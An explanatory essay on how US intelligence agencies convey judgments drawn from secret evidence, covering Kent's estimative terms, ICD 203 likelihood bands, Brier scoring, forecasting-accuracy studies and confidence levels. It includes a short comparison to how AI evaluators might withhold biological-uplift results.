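# Intelligence estimative language and public threat assessments as ways of attesting to secret evidence

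## Judging a claim when the evidence is secret

US intelligence agencies gather information in secret and deliver most of their conclusions to the president, senior officials and Congress. They also publish a few, usually without the evidence. On 26 February 2021, for example, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, released a four-page report, *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi*. Its main judgment is that Crown Prince Muhammad bin Salman approved an operation to "capture or kill" Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who was killed in Istanbul in October 2018.

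ODNI gave its grounds in general terms: the crown prince's control of decision-making in the kingdom, the involvement of one of his advisers and members of his bodyguard in the operation, and his support for violence against dissidents abroad. All of this is circumstantial. A reader who will never see the file can't tell from the four public pages whether the agencies also hold direct evidence, such as a recording of the order.

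The assessment is an attestation, a statement by someone who has seen the evidence to people who have not and must decide how far to rely on it. Unlike an attestation, a proof can be checked step by step without relying on its author. Expert opinion is closer to attestation. Most patients take a cardiologist's word about a scan, but other cardiologists can look at the same scan, and outsiders learn something from whether they agree. A second expert reviewing an intelligence judgment needs a security clearance and usually may not talk about what he or she saw. A leak gives the public some of the documents, but they often come from an unnamed person who picked them for a purpose, and no institution answers for the selection. Readers of an attestation can hold an institution responsible but cannot see the documents, so they have to judge the statement by its wording and by whatever they know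 about how its makers reached it and what those makers stood to gain.

### Who writes US intelligence judgments

The US intelligence community consists of 18 organizations, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the Director heads it. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. Congress created the Director's office after investigators of the 11 September 2001 attacks found that the agencies had failed to share what they knew about al-Qaeda. Jay Clayton, the ninth Director, took office on 3 August 2026 (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026).

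Many intelligence products come from a single agency and serve that agency's main customer. The CIA, for instance, writes chiefly for the White House, and the State Department's intelligence bureau writes chiefly for the Secretary of State. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) warns that, in such products, one analyst's view can reach the president without review by any other analyst who knows the subject equally well. The committee found that this had happened a number of times. A news story about what "US intelligence believes" may therefore reflect the view of one office, or of one person in it.

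A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative product and goes through far more hands. The National Intelligence Council, the body that coordinates assessments across the agencies, produces it under a national intelligence officer, a specialist in a region or subject. The Senate committee described the procedure as it stood in 2004:

1. A member of Congress, a military commander or someone in the executive branch asks for an estimate, and the Council sets out the questions it should answer.
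2. An agency analyst, a member of the Council's staff or an outside expert writes a draft.
3. Specialists from each agency comment on the draft and then meet to argue over the text. An agency that cannot persuade the others may record a dissent, a footnote giving its own view.
4. Outside experts usually read the result, and a board of agency heads approves it, typically on the day they receive it.

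Council officials told the committee that all this normally takes three to six months. Sherman Kent, who ran the Council's predecessor from 1952 to 1967, stressed that the findings belonged to the Director, who then headed the CIA. The agency chiefs could argue with the Director or dissent in a footnote, but they could not outvote him.

The Council has shrunk sharply since 2025, with about 20 staff leaving or losing their posts, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then Director, had already dismissed the Council's chair and vice chair in 2025, after the Council found that Venezuela's government was most likely not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. That finding contradicted the president's legal rationale for deporting alleged members.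 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that by July 2026 ODNI as a whole was a little more than half its January 2025 size.

According to officials cited in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), the CIA also stopped co-authoring Council assessments in 2025, though one official said it had resumed on some of them in recent months. In The Jerusalem Post's version of the story, *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, a CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully". Two former officials and a current one also said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views. If these officials are right, readers of a joint judgment from 2026 have more reason than they once did to ask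 how many agencies took part and whether those that disagreed felt free to say so.

### How a classified judgment becomes public

Analysts write nearly all of this for readers with clearances. A public version exists only when officials remove whatever would expose their sources and methods and release the rest. Congress sometimes forces them to publish. A 2019 law gave ODNI 30 days to name the Saudi officials it believed responsible for Khashoggi's death, but the first Trump administration kept the report from the public for over a year, according to Axios' *U.S. releases report finding Saudi prince approved Khashoggi operation* (2021). The report came out only after a new Director, Avril Haines, promised senators she would comply. Another law requires the Director to produce the annual threat assessment, an unclassified report on threats to the United States.

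Officials also publish by choice. In 2024 ODNI released the key judgments of an estimate on "gray zone" conflict, meaning hostile action short of open war, and its *National Intelligence Council* page presents the release as a transparency measure. A few more documents come out through Freedom of Information Act requests, including an internal paper on analysts' statements of confidence (ODNI 2024).

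Somebody in government has had a say in whether and when the public sees a judgment, whichever route it takes, so published judgments are a poor sample of what the agencies think, even when each one is honest. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that during Gabbard's tenure, material on Russian interference in the 2016 election that supported the president's views was selectively declassified.

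### The 2002 Iraq estimate and the 2004 reform act

In October 2002, as Congress debated authorizing war, the Council issued an estimate stating flatly that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Searchers found no such weapons after the 2003 invasion. The Senate committee concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, and that analysts had presented their judgments as facts. Readers in Congress and the White House could not see how little recent evidence there was, so Congress wanted someone to check that analysts stated their uncertainty.

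As Kerr (2004) pointed out in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the estimate contained numerous qualifiers and caveats. Some of them made Iraq's weapons programs sound larger than the evidence showed. Analysts wrote that they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's weapons efforts because Iraq was hiding the rest, but they did not add that the programs might be dormant. The agencies made matters worse by finishing the estimate in under three weeks and skipping the usual outside review. The Council's vice chairman later told the committee that outside experts would only have formed "an amen chorus".

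Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* in response to both the 11 September attacks and the Iraq estimate, according to ODNI's internal paper. The act's requirement is narrower than summaries often suggest, because it applies to reviewers rather than analysts. Under section 1019, the Director must appoint someone to review finished intelligence products, and the reviews should include whether those products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". ODNI set the rule for analysts in 2007, when it issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), its standards for analysis.

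Colin Powell (2004), then Secretary of State, also asked for independent review in *Intelligence Reform*. He had argued the case against Iraq before the United Nations. He told senators that the agencies made thousands of judgments a year and almost never checked later which had been right. He repeated an old rule he gave his own intelligence officers: "Tell me what you know; tell me what you don't know". Only after that, he wanted to hear what they thought was most likely to happen.

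### Why an evaluator of AI models might withhold results

Developers and outside evaluators of AI models face a version of the agencies' problem. Among other things, they try to measure uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task from using an AI model. In a simple uplift study, researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each gets. For biological weapons, they would normally use a harmless stand-in for the real task. An AI-bio attestation is an attestation about how far an AI model could help someone cause biological harm, with some or all of the evidence withheld.

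There are good reasons to withhold the evidence. A transcript in which a model correctly solves a hard step in making a pathogen is a set of instructions. An attacker could use a table of the steps where the model helped or failed to decide where to use the model and where to look for a human expert. A description of how testers got past the model's safeguards would help others do the same. Publishing the test questions also spoils them for later use, since they may end up in the next model's training data.

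Intelligence agencies hide evidence mostly to protect how they obtained it, so they can often release it once the informant is safe or the satellite is obsolete. Hazardous biological details stay dangerous, because a method that works now will still work later. Some of the evidence behind an AI-bio attestation may therefore never become public, and readers cannot count on later declassification to settle who was right.

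Developers can also withhold results for bad reasons, which outsiders cannot distinguish from good ones. A developer that wants to sell a model has an interest in reporting a reassuring result and hiding a weak experiment. It could write "the model provides no significant uplift" after a large controlled trial or after two employees questioned the model for an afternoon.

### The reader's four questions

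A reader deciding how far to rely on an attestation needs to know how likely the claim is, how well founded the judgment is, what sources it comes from, and who disagrees. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current text of ICD 203, requires analysts to address all four. It includes a table that matches likelihood terms to percentages, and it covers confidence levels, which are the ratings of high, moderate or low that analysts give to the basis for a judgment.

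It is easy to confuse how likely a claim is with how well founded that estimate is. Someone who has seen about five hundred heads in a thousand coin tosses has excellent grounds for putting the chance of heads at 50 percent. Someone who has heard one rumor about a coup might also say 50 percent, but the next rumor could change that figure a lot. In the Iraq estimate, analysts judged that Iraq had renewed production of chemical weapons and might hold 500 metric tons of agent. They based this largely on an earlier judgment that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons around, which they had based largely on another judgment, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of weapons activity. The Senate committee called this "layering". Each step added doubt that the estimate did not report.

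Sources need separate attention because a judgment can look well supported and still depend on one person. Most of the reporting on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from a single human source whom US intelligence had never been able to question directly. Disagreement between agencies also matters. The Air Force dissented from the judgment that Iraq's small drones were probably meant to deliver biological agents, and the committee later found that the Air Force's footnote fitted the evidence better than the main text did, which a count of agencies would not have shown. Powell told the senators that he took little comfort from any judgment that began "most agencies believe", comparing it to giving a dentist a vote on how to treat a heart problem.

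The Khashoggi assessment does poorly on these questions, though ODNI wrote it long after the reforms. It attaches no likelihood term to its main judgment, although it calls it "highly unlikely" that Saudi officials would have mounted such an operation without the crown prince's authorization. "High confidence" applies only to a list of 18 people whom the agencies held complicit or responsible. The assessment discloses almost nothing about its sources apart from one adviser's public remark. It records no dissent, and ODNI (2021) stated that it had coordinated the text with the other agencies, which suggests that they agreed but does not establish it.

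ODNI acknowledged that it did not know how far in advance Saudi officials decided to harm Khashoggi, or whether the people on the list knew beforehand that he would die. A reader can fairly conclude that the agencies jointly held the crown prince responsible, and can see part of their reasoning. But a reader cannot tell from the text whether they thought the chance that he approved the operation was closer to 60 percent or 99 percent.

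## Probability words and the numbers behind them

### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, the US office that then produced National Intelligence Estimates wrote one on whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

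As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, the panel that had agreed on the wording. Their answers ranged from odds of about 20 to 80 to odds of 80 to 20, so members who thought an attack improbable had approved the same sentence as members who thought it very probable. A vague phrase can hide a disagreement that should have been recorded in a footnote. The disagreement shook Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department had. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the board had really agreed on anything in the other twenty-eight.

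Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, drew up some rules. They kept the word "possible" for important things that are neither certain nor ruled out and to which nobody can attach odds. They allowed no modifiers, so analysts could no longer write of "serious" or "distinct" possibilities. For everything else they wanted a table of odds. Their first attempt began with 11 phrases and gave each one a number. They dropped it because the evidence seldom supported such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them anyway. The second attempt began with the numbers and had five steps:

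| Kent's term | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The steps do not quite cover the scale, since nothing corresponds to 15 percent, for instance, and Kent was not entirely consistent in using them. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30 percent in the table, yet he told readers that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four. He also saw that calling a 30 percent chance of something grave "unlikely" would make important news sound trivial.

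Some colleagues liked the table and pinned it to their walls, while others laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. One of them told him that he was using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets wanted to keep expressions such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which let a writer hint at odds that the evidence could not support. Kent thought this was fudging, but he conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen word.

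Rank was also an obstacle, because nobody was going to tell the Director of Central Intelligence that a phrase he had just scribbled on yellow paper was against the rules. "We believe" entered the vocabulary that way, as a synonym for "probable", and others followed. Meanwhile, the government's photo-interpreters were using "possible" for roughly what Kent meant by "probable". In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's article, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about the rest. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his colleagues. In its later introduction to his article, the CIA concedes that his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

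### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency went further than Kent and printed the percentages. In *If the Weatherman Can*, Marchio (2014) traced this experiment mainly to complaints from the Pentagon, above all from Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, who was tired of phrases like "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency a few months into the trial, told Marchio that he and an earlier director had felt that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could too.

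From January 1976, analysts on selected reports gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the source material. The agency then asked 750 readers of one of the products for their opinions, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said the figures increased their confidence in the agency's judgments, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in that product.

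The survey is weak evidence for using numbers. Five in six readers did not answer, and those with strong views may have been the most likely to reply. Readers' greater confidence in a judgment also does not make the judgment better, and critics of percentages feared that numbers would increase confidence in this way.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for another two years in some form. Marchio found no document explaining why it stopped, but he identified several likely reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. A CIA research center interviewed 97 producers and consumers of intelligence that spring, and none of them mentioned the numerical experiments as something to copy. Wilson's successor had doubted from the start that the practice was feasible or useful. Some of the analysts who took part warned that a percentage could make a hunch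 look like a measurement. One of them, Don Mathis, gave the more practical explanation that some analysts had too little training and nobody consistently checked which judgments had come true. Without those checks, analysts could not know whether a 70 percent estimate should have been 50 percent.

Later estimates only occasionally used numbers. A 1983 estimate on the Soviet space program defined its own five-step scale, and at least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages for a key judgment. *It Matters Whether Probabilities Are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016) cites an earlier analysis by Friedman and Zeckhauser of declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. It found that the wording of the probability had no clear numerical equivalent in 96 percent of key judgments. These estimates date from the year Kent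 published his article onward, so his table evidently did not give analysts' words a settled meaning. Anyone scoring those judgments today must first guess what the analysts meant.

The Iraq intelligence failure renewed interest in the subject. From about 2005, the National Intelligence Council included a page in its estimates explaining its terms, with a line running from "remote" to "almost certainly" but no percentages. According to Marchio, ODNI staff drafted standards for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008 but never got them approved. The intelligence community as a whole had no agreed numbers until the 2015 rewrite of ICD 203, half a century after Kent's article.

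### The seven bands of ICD 203

ODNI requires an analytic product that expresses likelihood to use one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 4 points |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 15 points |
| Unlikely | Improbable (improbably) | 20–45% | 25 points |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 10 points |
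| Likely | Probable (probably) | 55–80% | 25 points |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 15 points |
| Almost certain(ly) | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 4 points |

ODNI "strongly" encourages analysts not to mix the two sets. If they do, they must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. Otherwise, a reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next might reasonably think they mean different probabilities. Nothing in the text forbids analysts from putting a percentage next to the term.

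Neighboring bands share an edge, so an analyst who believes that the chance of a coup is exactly 20 percent can call it either "very unlikely" or "unlikely", and one who believes it is 80 percent can call it "likely" or "very likely". This matters mainly because people prefer round numbers, such as 20 and 80, when they estimate probabilities.

The bands vary in width. "Likely" and "unlikely" each span 25 points, so two analysts whose estimates differ by 20 points can use the same word in good faith. The outer bands span only 4 points each, but "almost no chance" still covers both a 1 percent risk and a 5 percent risk, which is five times as large. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster would want to know which risk it faced.

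ODNI's scale also has no term for probabilities above 99 percent, so analysts who are that sure can either understate their judgment as "almost certain" or state it as fact, as the Council did in 2002 about Iraq's chemical weapons. The scale has no term for one chance in a thousand or one in a million either, which matters most when the event would be catastrophic.

Other bodies use different scales. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for government analysts, publishes a "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, has its own scale for the scientists who write its reports.

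| UK yardstick | Approximate range | Climate panel | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
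| Almost certain | 95–100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its percentage ranges, while neighbouring ranges on the American scale share endpoints. The gaps settle the boundary problem by discouraging fine distinctions there, but an analyst whose estimate is 22 percent has to move it up or down. The British scale also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent tried to ban, though it at least has a number attached.

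The climate panel's ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" means 66 percent or more, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". This lets the panel state a minimum probability without claiming to know how much higher the actual probability is. The panel also has a term for outcomes with a probability below 1 percent, and three optional extra terms, including "extremely likely" for 95 percent or more.

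Readers need to check which scale each of these documents uses. American and British intelligence analysts would call an event with a 60 percent chance "likely," while climate scientists would call it "about as likely as not."

### Scoring a forecast

Once a probability word has a numerical range, outsiders can test the forecasts that use it, if they can find out what happened. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an analyst gives a 70 percent chance to each of 200 events and about 140 of them happen, the analyst is well calibrated at 70 percent. A single event is weak evidence of calibration, because a 70 percent forecast that fails may be a bad judgment or bad luck.

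Calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose one country in fifty has a coup in a typical year. An analyst who gives every country a 2 percent chance every year will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone tell which countries are at greater risk. A good forecaster also has to separate the events that will happen from those that won't, an ability researchers call discrimination.

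The usual measure that takes account of both is the Brier score. For each forecast, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all the forecasts:

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast, *o* the outcome and *N* the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

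The score makes it possible to work out what a vague word costs. Suppose that an analyst puts the chance of an event at 78 percent, and that this is exactly right. If the report gives the number, the expected score is:

0.78 × (1 − 0.78)² + 0.22 × (0 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.172

Under ICD 203 the analyst writes "likely" instead. A reader who knows only the band might reasonably take its midpoint, 67.5 percent. The expected score then becomes:

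0.78 × (1 − 0.675)² + 0.22 × (0 − 0.675)² ≈ 0.183

The difference is (0.78 − 0.675)² ≈ 0.011, an increase of about 6 percent. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the reader takes it to be *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the unavoidable uncertainty of the event, and the second is the amount the misreading adds.

Because errors are squared, small misreadings add little to the Brier score, so a scale can do well on it and still be a poor guide to rare disasters. If an analyst means 1 percent and the reader takes the midpoint of "almost no chance", 3 percent, the expected score rises by only 0.0004, even though the reader now believes the risk is three times as large as the analyst meant.

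### How much accuracy the bands lose

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, ran this kind of calculation on 888,328 real forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The project was a team of volunteers who competed in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 volunteers in the study gave percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the band it fell in, recalculated the Brier scores, and compared them with the originals question by question.

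They tried four sets of bands. Two were versions of the seven likelihood terms, one with ICD 203's widths and one with seven equal widths. A three-band version stood for low, moderate and high confidence, which many writers use as if they were probabilities. In a two-band version, forecasts were simply above or below 50 percent, which is about all a reader learns from a bare "we assess". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, meaning the accuracy lost:

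| Forecasters | Original score | ICD 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| "Superforecasters" | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year. Their percentage losses from rounding look extreme partly because their scores were so low before rounding. A 98 percent forecast of something that happens scores 0.0004. If the forecast is rounded to 75 percent, the midpoint of the upper half of the scale, it scores 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. Medians are less sensitive to such cases, and the superforecasters' median loss under ICD 203's bands was 1.7 percent.

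Friedman and colleagues present these results as a case against verbal scales. The losses are consistent, but the first column of percentages is fairly favorable to ODNI, whose bands reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent for most forecasters. The narrow outer bands that make the scale look lopsided are a large part of the reason, since seven equal bands reduced the best forecasters' accuracy far more. The heavy losses come from stating no likelihood at all, so by this measure writing "we assess" alone is much worse than writing "likely".

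The researchers also calculated, for each question, the fewest equal bands forecasters could use without a statistically detectable typical loss of accuracy. The average was about six, but 42 percent of the questions required more than seven. Superforecasters could use about 11 bands on average. Forecasters who had received an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions than the rest. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for accuracy.

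This evidence applies only partly to intelligence work. The forecasters were volunteers, and on average they made their forecasts only 76 days before a question closed. They dealt only with future events, whereas many intelligence judgments concern what is already true, such as whether a country has a weapon. The calculation also assumes that readers take each word to mean the middle of the right band, which understates what is lost by using words.

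### Forecasting records that disagree

The best record of forecasts from a working intelligence unit comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines 1,514 forecasts from reports that one unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had attached numbers to their probability words. One wrote, for example, that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Subject specialists then established what had happened.

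The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes broke the score into three parts: 0.240 for the inherent uncertainty of the events, minus 0.182 for the analysts' discrimination, plus 0.016 for their miscalibration. The analysts were therefore very good at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but slightly off in the probabilities they gave.

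The analysts erred toward caution. Events they called probable happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called improbable happened less often. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts closer to 0 or 100 percent, for instance by replacing 75 percent with 90 percent and 90 percent with 100 percent, the average gap between forecast and outcome fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, which is consistent with their being more careful when a mistake would have worse consequences.

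Mandel and Barnes later found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the unit's forecasting skill. Easy forecasts were a concern because analysts write their own, and one such as "no war in the next six months" is usually safe. Their study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration and some underconfidence. However, they could translate only 2,013 of those forecasts into numbers, so the calibration of more than four in ten is unknown.

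Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found nearly the opposite. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending military colleges in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. Each respondent estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most of the statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and a smaller number were forecasts.

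Statements that these officials rated 90 percent likely were true about 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so the typical participant would have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question. Friedman calculated that 96 percent of them would have improved by being less certain on every question.

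They also tended to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked half of one group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two answers should add up to 100 percent at most, but across 280 questions of this kind the average total was 110 percent. The same bias may have contributed to the trouble in 2002. Analysts who asked whether Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges, without giving equal attention to whether they were for rockets, may have been more likely to say yes.

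The Canadian analysts said 75 percent when they could have said 90, while Friedman's officials said 90 percent when they should have said less than 60. This is most likely because Friedman measured quick individual intuition, as he says himself, while Mandel and Barnes measured the finished product of an office. The Canadian analysts wrote about a region they followed for a living, in reports that went to policymakers. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions on many subjects in one sitting, with nothing at stake and instructions not to look anything up. The choice of questions also matters, because an analyst can leave out a forecast that nobody could make with any assurance, but a survey respondent has to give a number. Mandel and Barnes also had to set aside about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, although their results held up when they gave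 those cases rough scores.

If that is right, how much a reader trusts an estimate should depend on how it was made. Specialists' considered judgment on their own subject may deserve to be read as stated, or even a little more strongly, while an official's off-the-cuff "90 percent" in an interview deserves much less confidence than the number implies.

It is hard to say whether US estimates resemble the Canadian ones. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US estimates, which were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports*, scored 99 forecasts by US analysts and found poor calibration overall, with overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. The forecasts were in words, so readers had to supply the numbers, and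 some of the error may come from them. Both sets are small. According to Friedman, US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their own accuracy, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

Access to secret evidence does not guarantee an accurate probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Good Judgment Project's methods produced forecasts about 30 percent more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information. Mellers and Tetlock helped run the project, and the 30 percent figure compares pooled forecasts from well-organized volunteers with an internal prediction market, not with finished estimates.

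### Words or numbers

The oldest argument for words is that numbers imply more precision than analysts have. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, doubted that an analyst who says 7 in 10 rather than 6 in 10 is reporting anything more than a stronger feeling. If a feeling is all the analyst has, "likely" is more honest. The tournament data are a fair reply for short-term forecasts, where the finer distinctions did carry information. Nobody has comparable data for questions that take twenty years to resolve, and Lowenthal may well be right about those.

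Experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser did not support a related fear, that policymakers will find "65 percent" more scientific than "likely" and rush into action. Participants read fictional proposals, among them a hostage rescue in Syria, with the odds given in words to some and in percentages to others. In one group of 199 officials, support for the rescue averaged 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with numbers, and those given numbers were more willing to wait for further information. A large online sample was also more cautious with numbers. In another group of 208 officials, the effect also leaned toward caution but was too weak to be sure of. The missions were imaginary, however, and caution is not always right.

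The better argument for words is that using numbers may make the people who write estimates less accurate. In a second experiment, the same researchers had officials judge statements about foreign policy in either percentages or likelihood terms. When both were scored comparably, officials who used percentages did 13 percent worse, mostly because they gave more extreme estimates. The gap shrank to 6 percent when the researchers applied ICD 203's bands, so some of it came from the scoring method. Officials were also overconfident when they used words. In Friedman's later survey, statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Training seems to help more than vocabulary. Friedman had some officials, chosen at random, spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had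 not read it. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show how long the benefit lasts.

The simplest argument for numbers is that people misunderstand words. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30 percent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouragement. A number would have prevented that mistake. The poets reply, correctly, that readers who are careless with words can be careless with numbers too, treating 30 percent as "no" and 70 percent as "yes", but those readers have at least received the information.

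Numbers can also show small changes in judgment. When an analyst learns something that raises an estimate from 60 to 75 percent, the ICD 203 term is still "likely." Analysts are free to explain the change in prose, and ODNI requires them to say when a major judgment has changed, but without a figure they can't easily say how far the odds rose.

Numbers also make forecasters more accountable. Anyone can score a numerical forecast later, while an analyst who wrote "a serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens. But scoring requires that somebody keep the records, which was Mathis's complaint about the 1976 trial, and that the forecast name an event people can recognize when it comes. A fifth of the Canadian forecasts that had usable numbers failed the second requirement. For example, a forecast of a 70 percent chance that a country will test a missile by the end of June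 can be scored, but a forecast of a 70 percent chance that it will remain a serious threat probably never can.

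## What high, moderate and low confidence mean

Analysts use "likely" to give the chance of an event, and confidence levels to show how well supported that judgment is, such as whether it rests on ten good sources or one rumor. In the years after the Iraq failure, the National Intelligence Council began to define the levels in a box headed "What We Mean When We Say". The definitions below come from its November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, whose key judgments Treverton (2013) reprinted in *CIA Support to Policymakers*.

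| Level | What the Council meant |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment, or both. The judgment could still be wrong. |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but it is not good enough or well enough corroborated for "high". |
| Low | The information is of doubtful credibility or plausibility, or too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or analysts have significant concerns about the sources. |

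The US Intelligence Community's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) distinguishes confidence from likelihood and ties confidence to evidence, reasoning and precedents. In the assessment itself, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency judged that Russia's government had hoped to improve Donald Trump's chances in the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Agencies can agree on a conclusion but differ over how well the evidence supports it. None of the three used a likelihood term, however, so a reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency also thought the conclusion less probable.

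The Council's definitions allow an analyst with poor information to claim high confidence if the question is easy enough. They also make plausibility one of the tests for moderate and low confidence, and whether a report seems plausible depends partly on how likely its contents seemed beforehand. Confidence therefore depends partly on likelihood, though the Council wanted to keep the two separate.

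A confidence level also applies only to the specific claim it is attached to. In 2007 the agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003 and that the halt had lasted at least several years. But the Department of Energy and the Council had only moderate confidence that the halted activities were Iran's entire program, because there were gaps in the intelligence.

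### Two sentences instead of one

ODNI has never defined the three levels in ICD 203. The current text states that analysts' confidence may be based on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their own understanding of the topic. It doesn't specify how much of these is enough for "high", so two agencies could follow the directive and still rate the same evidence differently. Analysts must explain their uncertainty but don't have to use the levels. Analysts who use them may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

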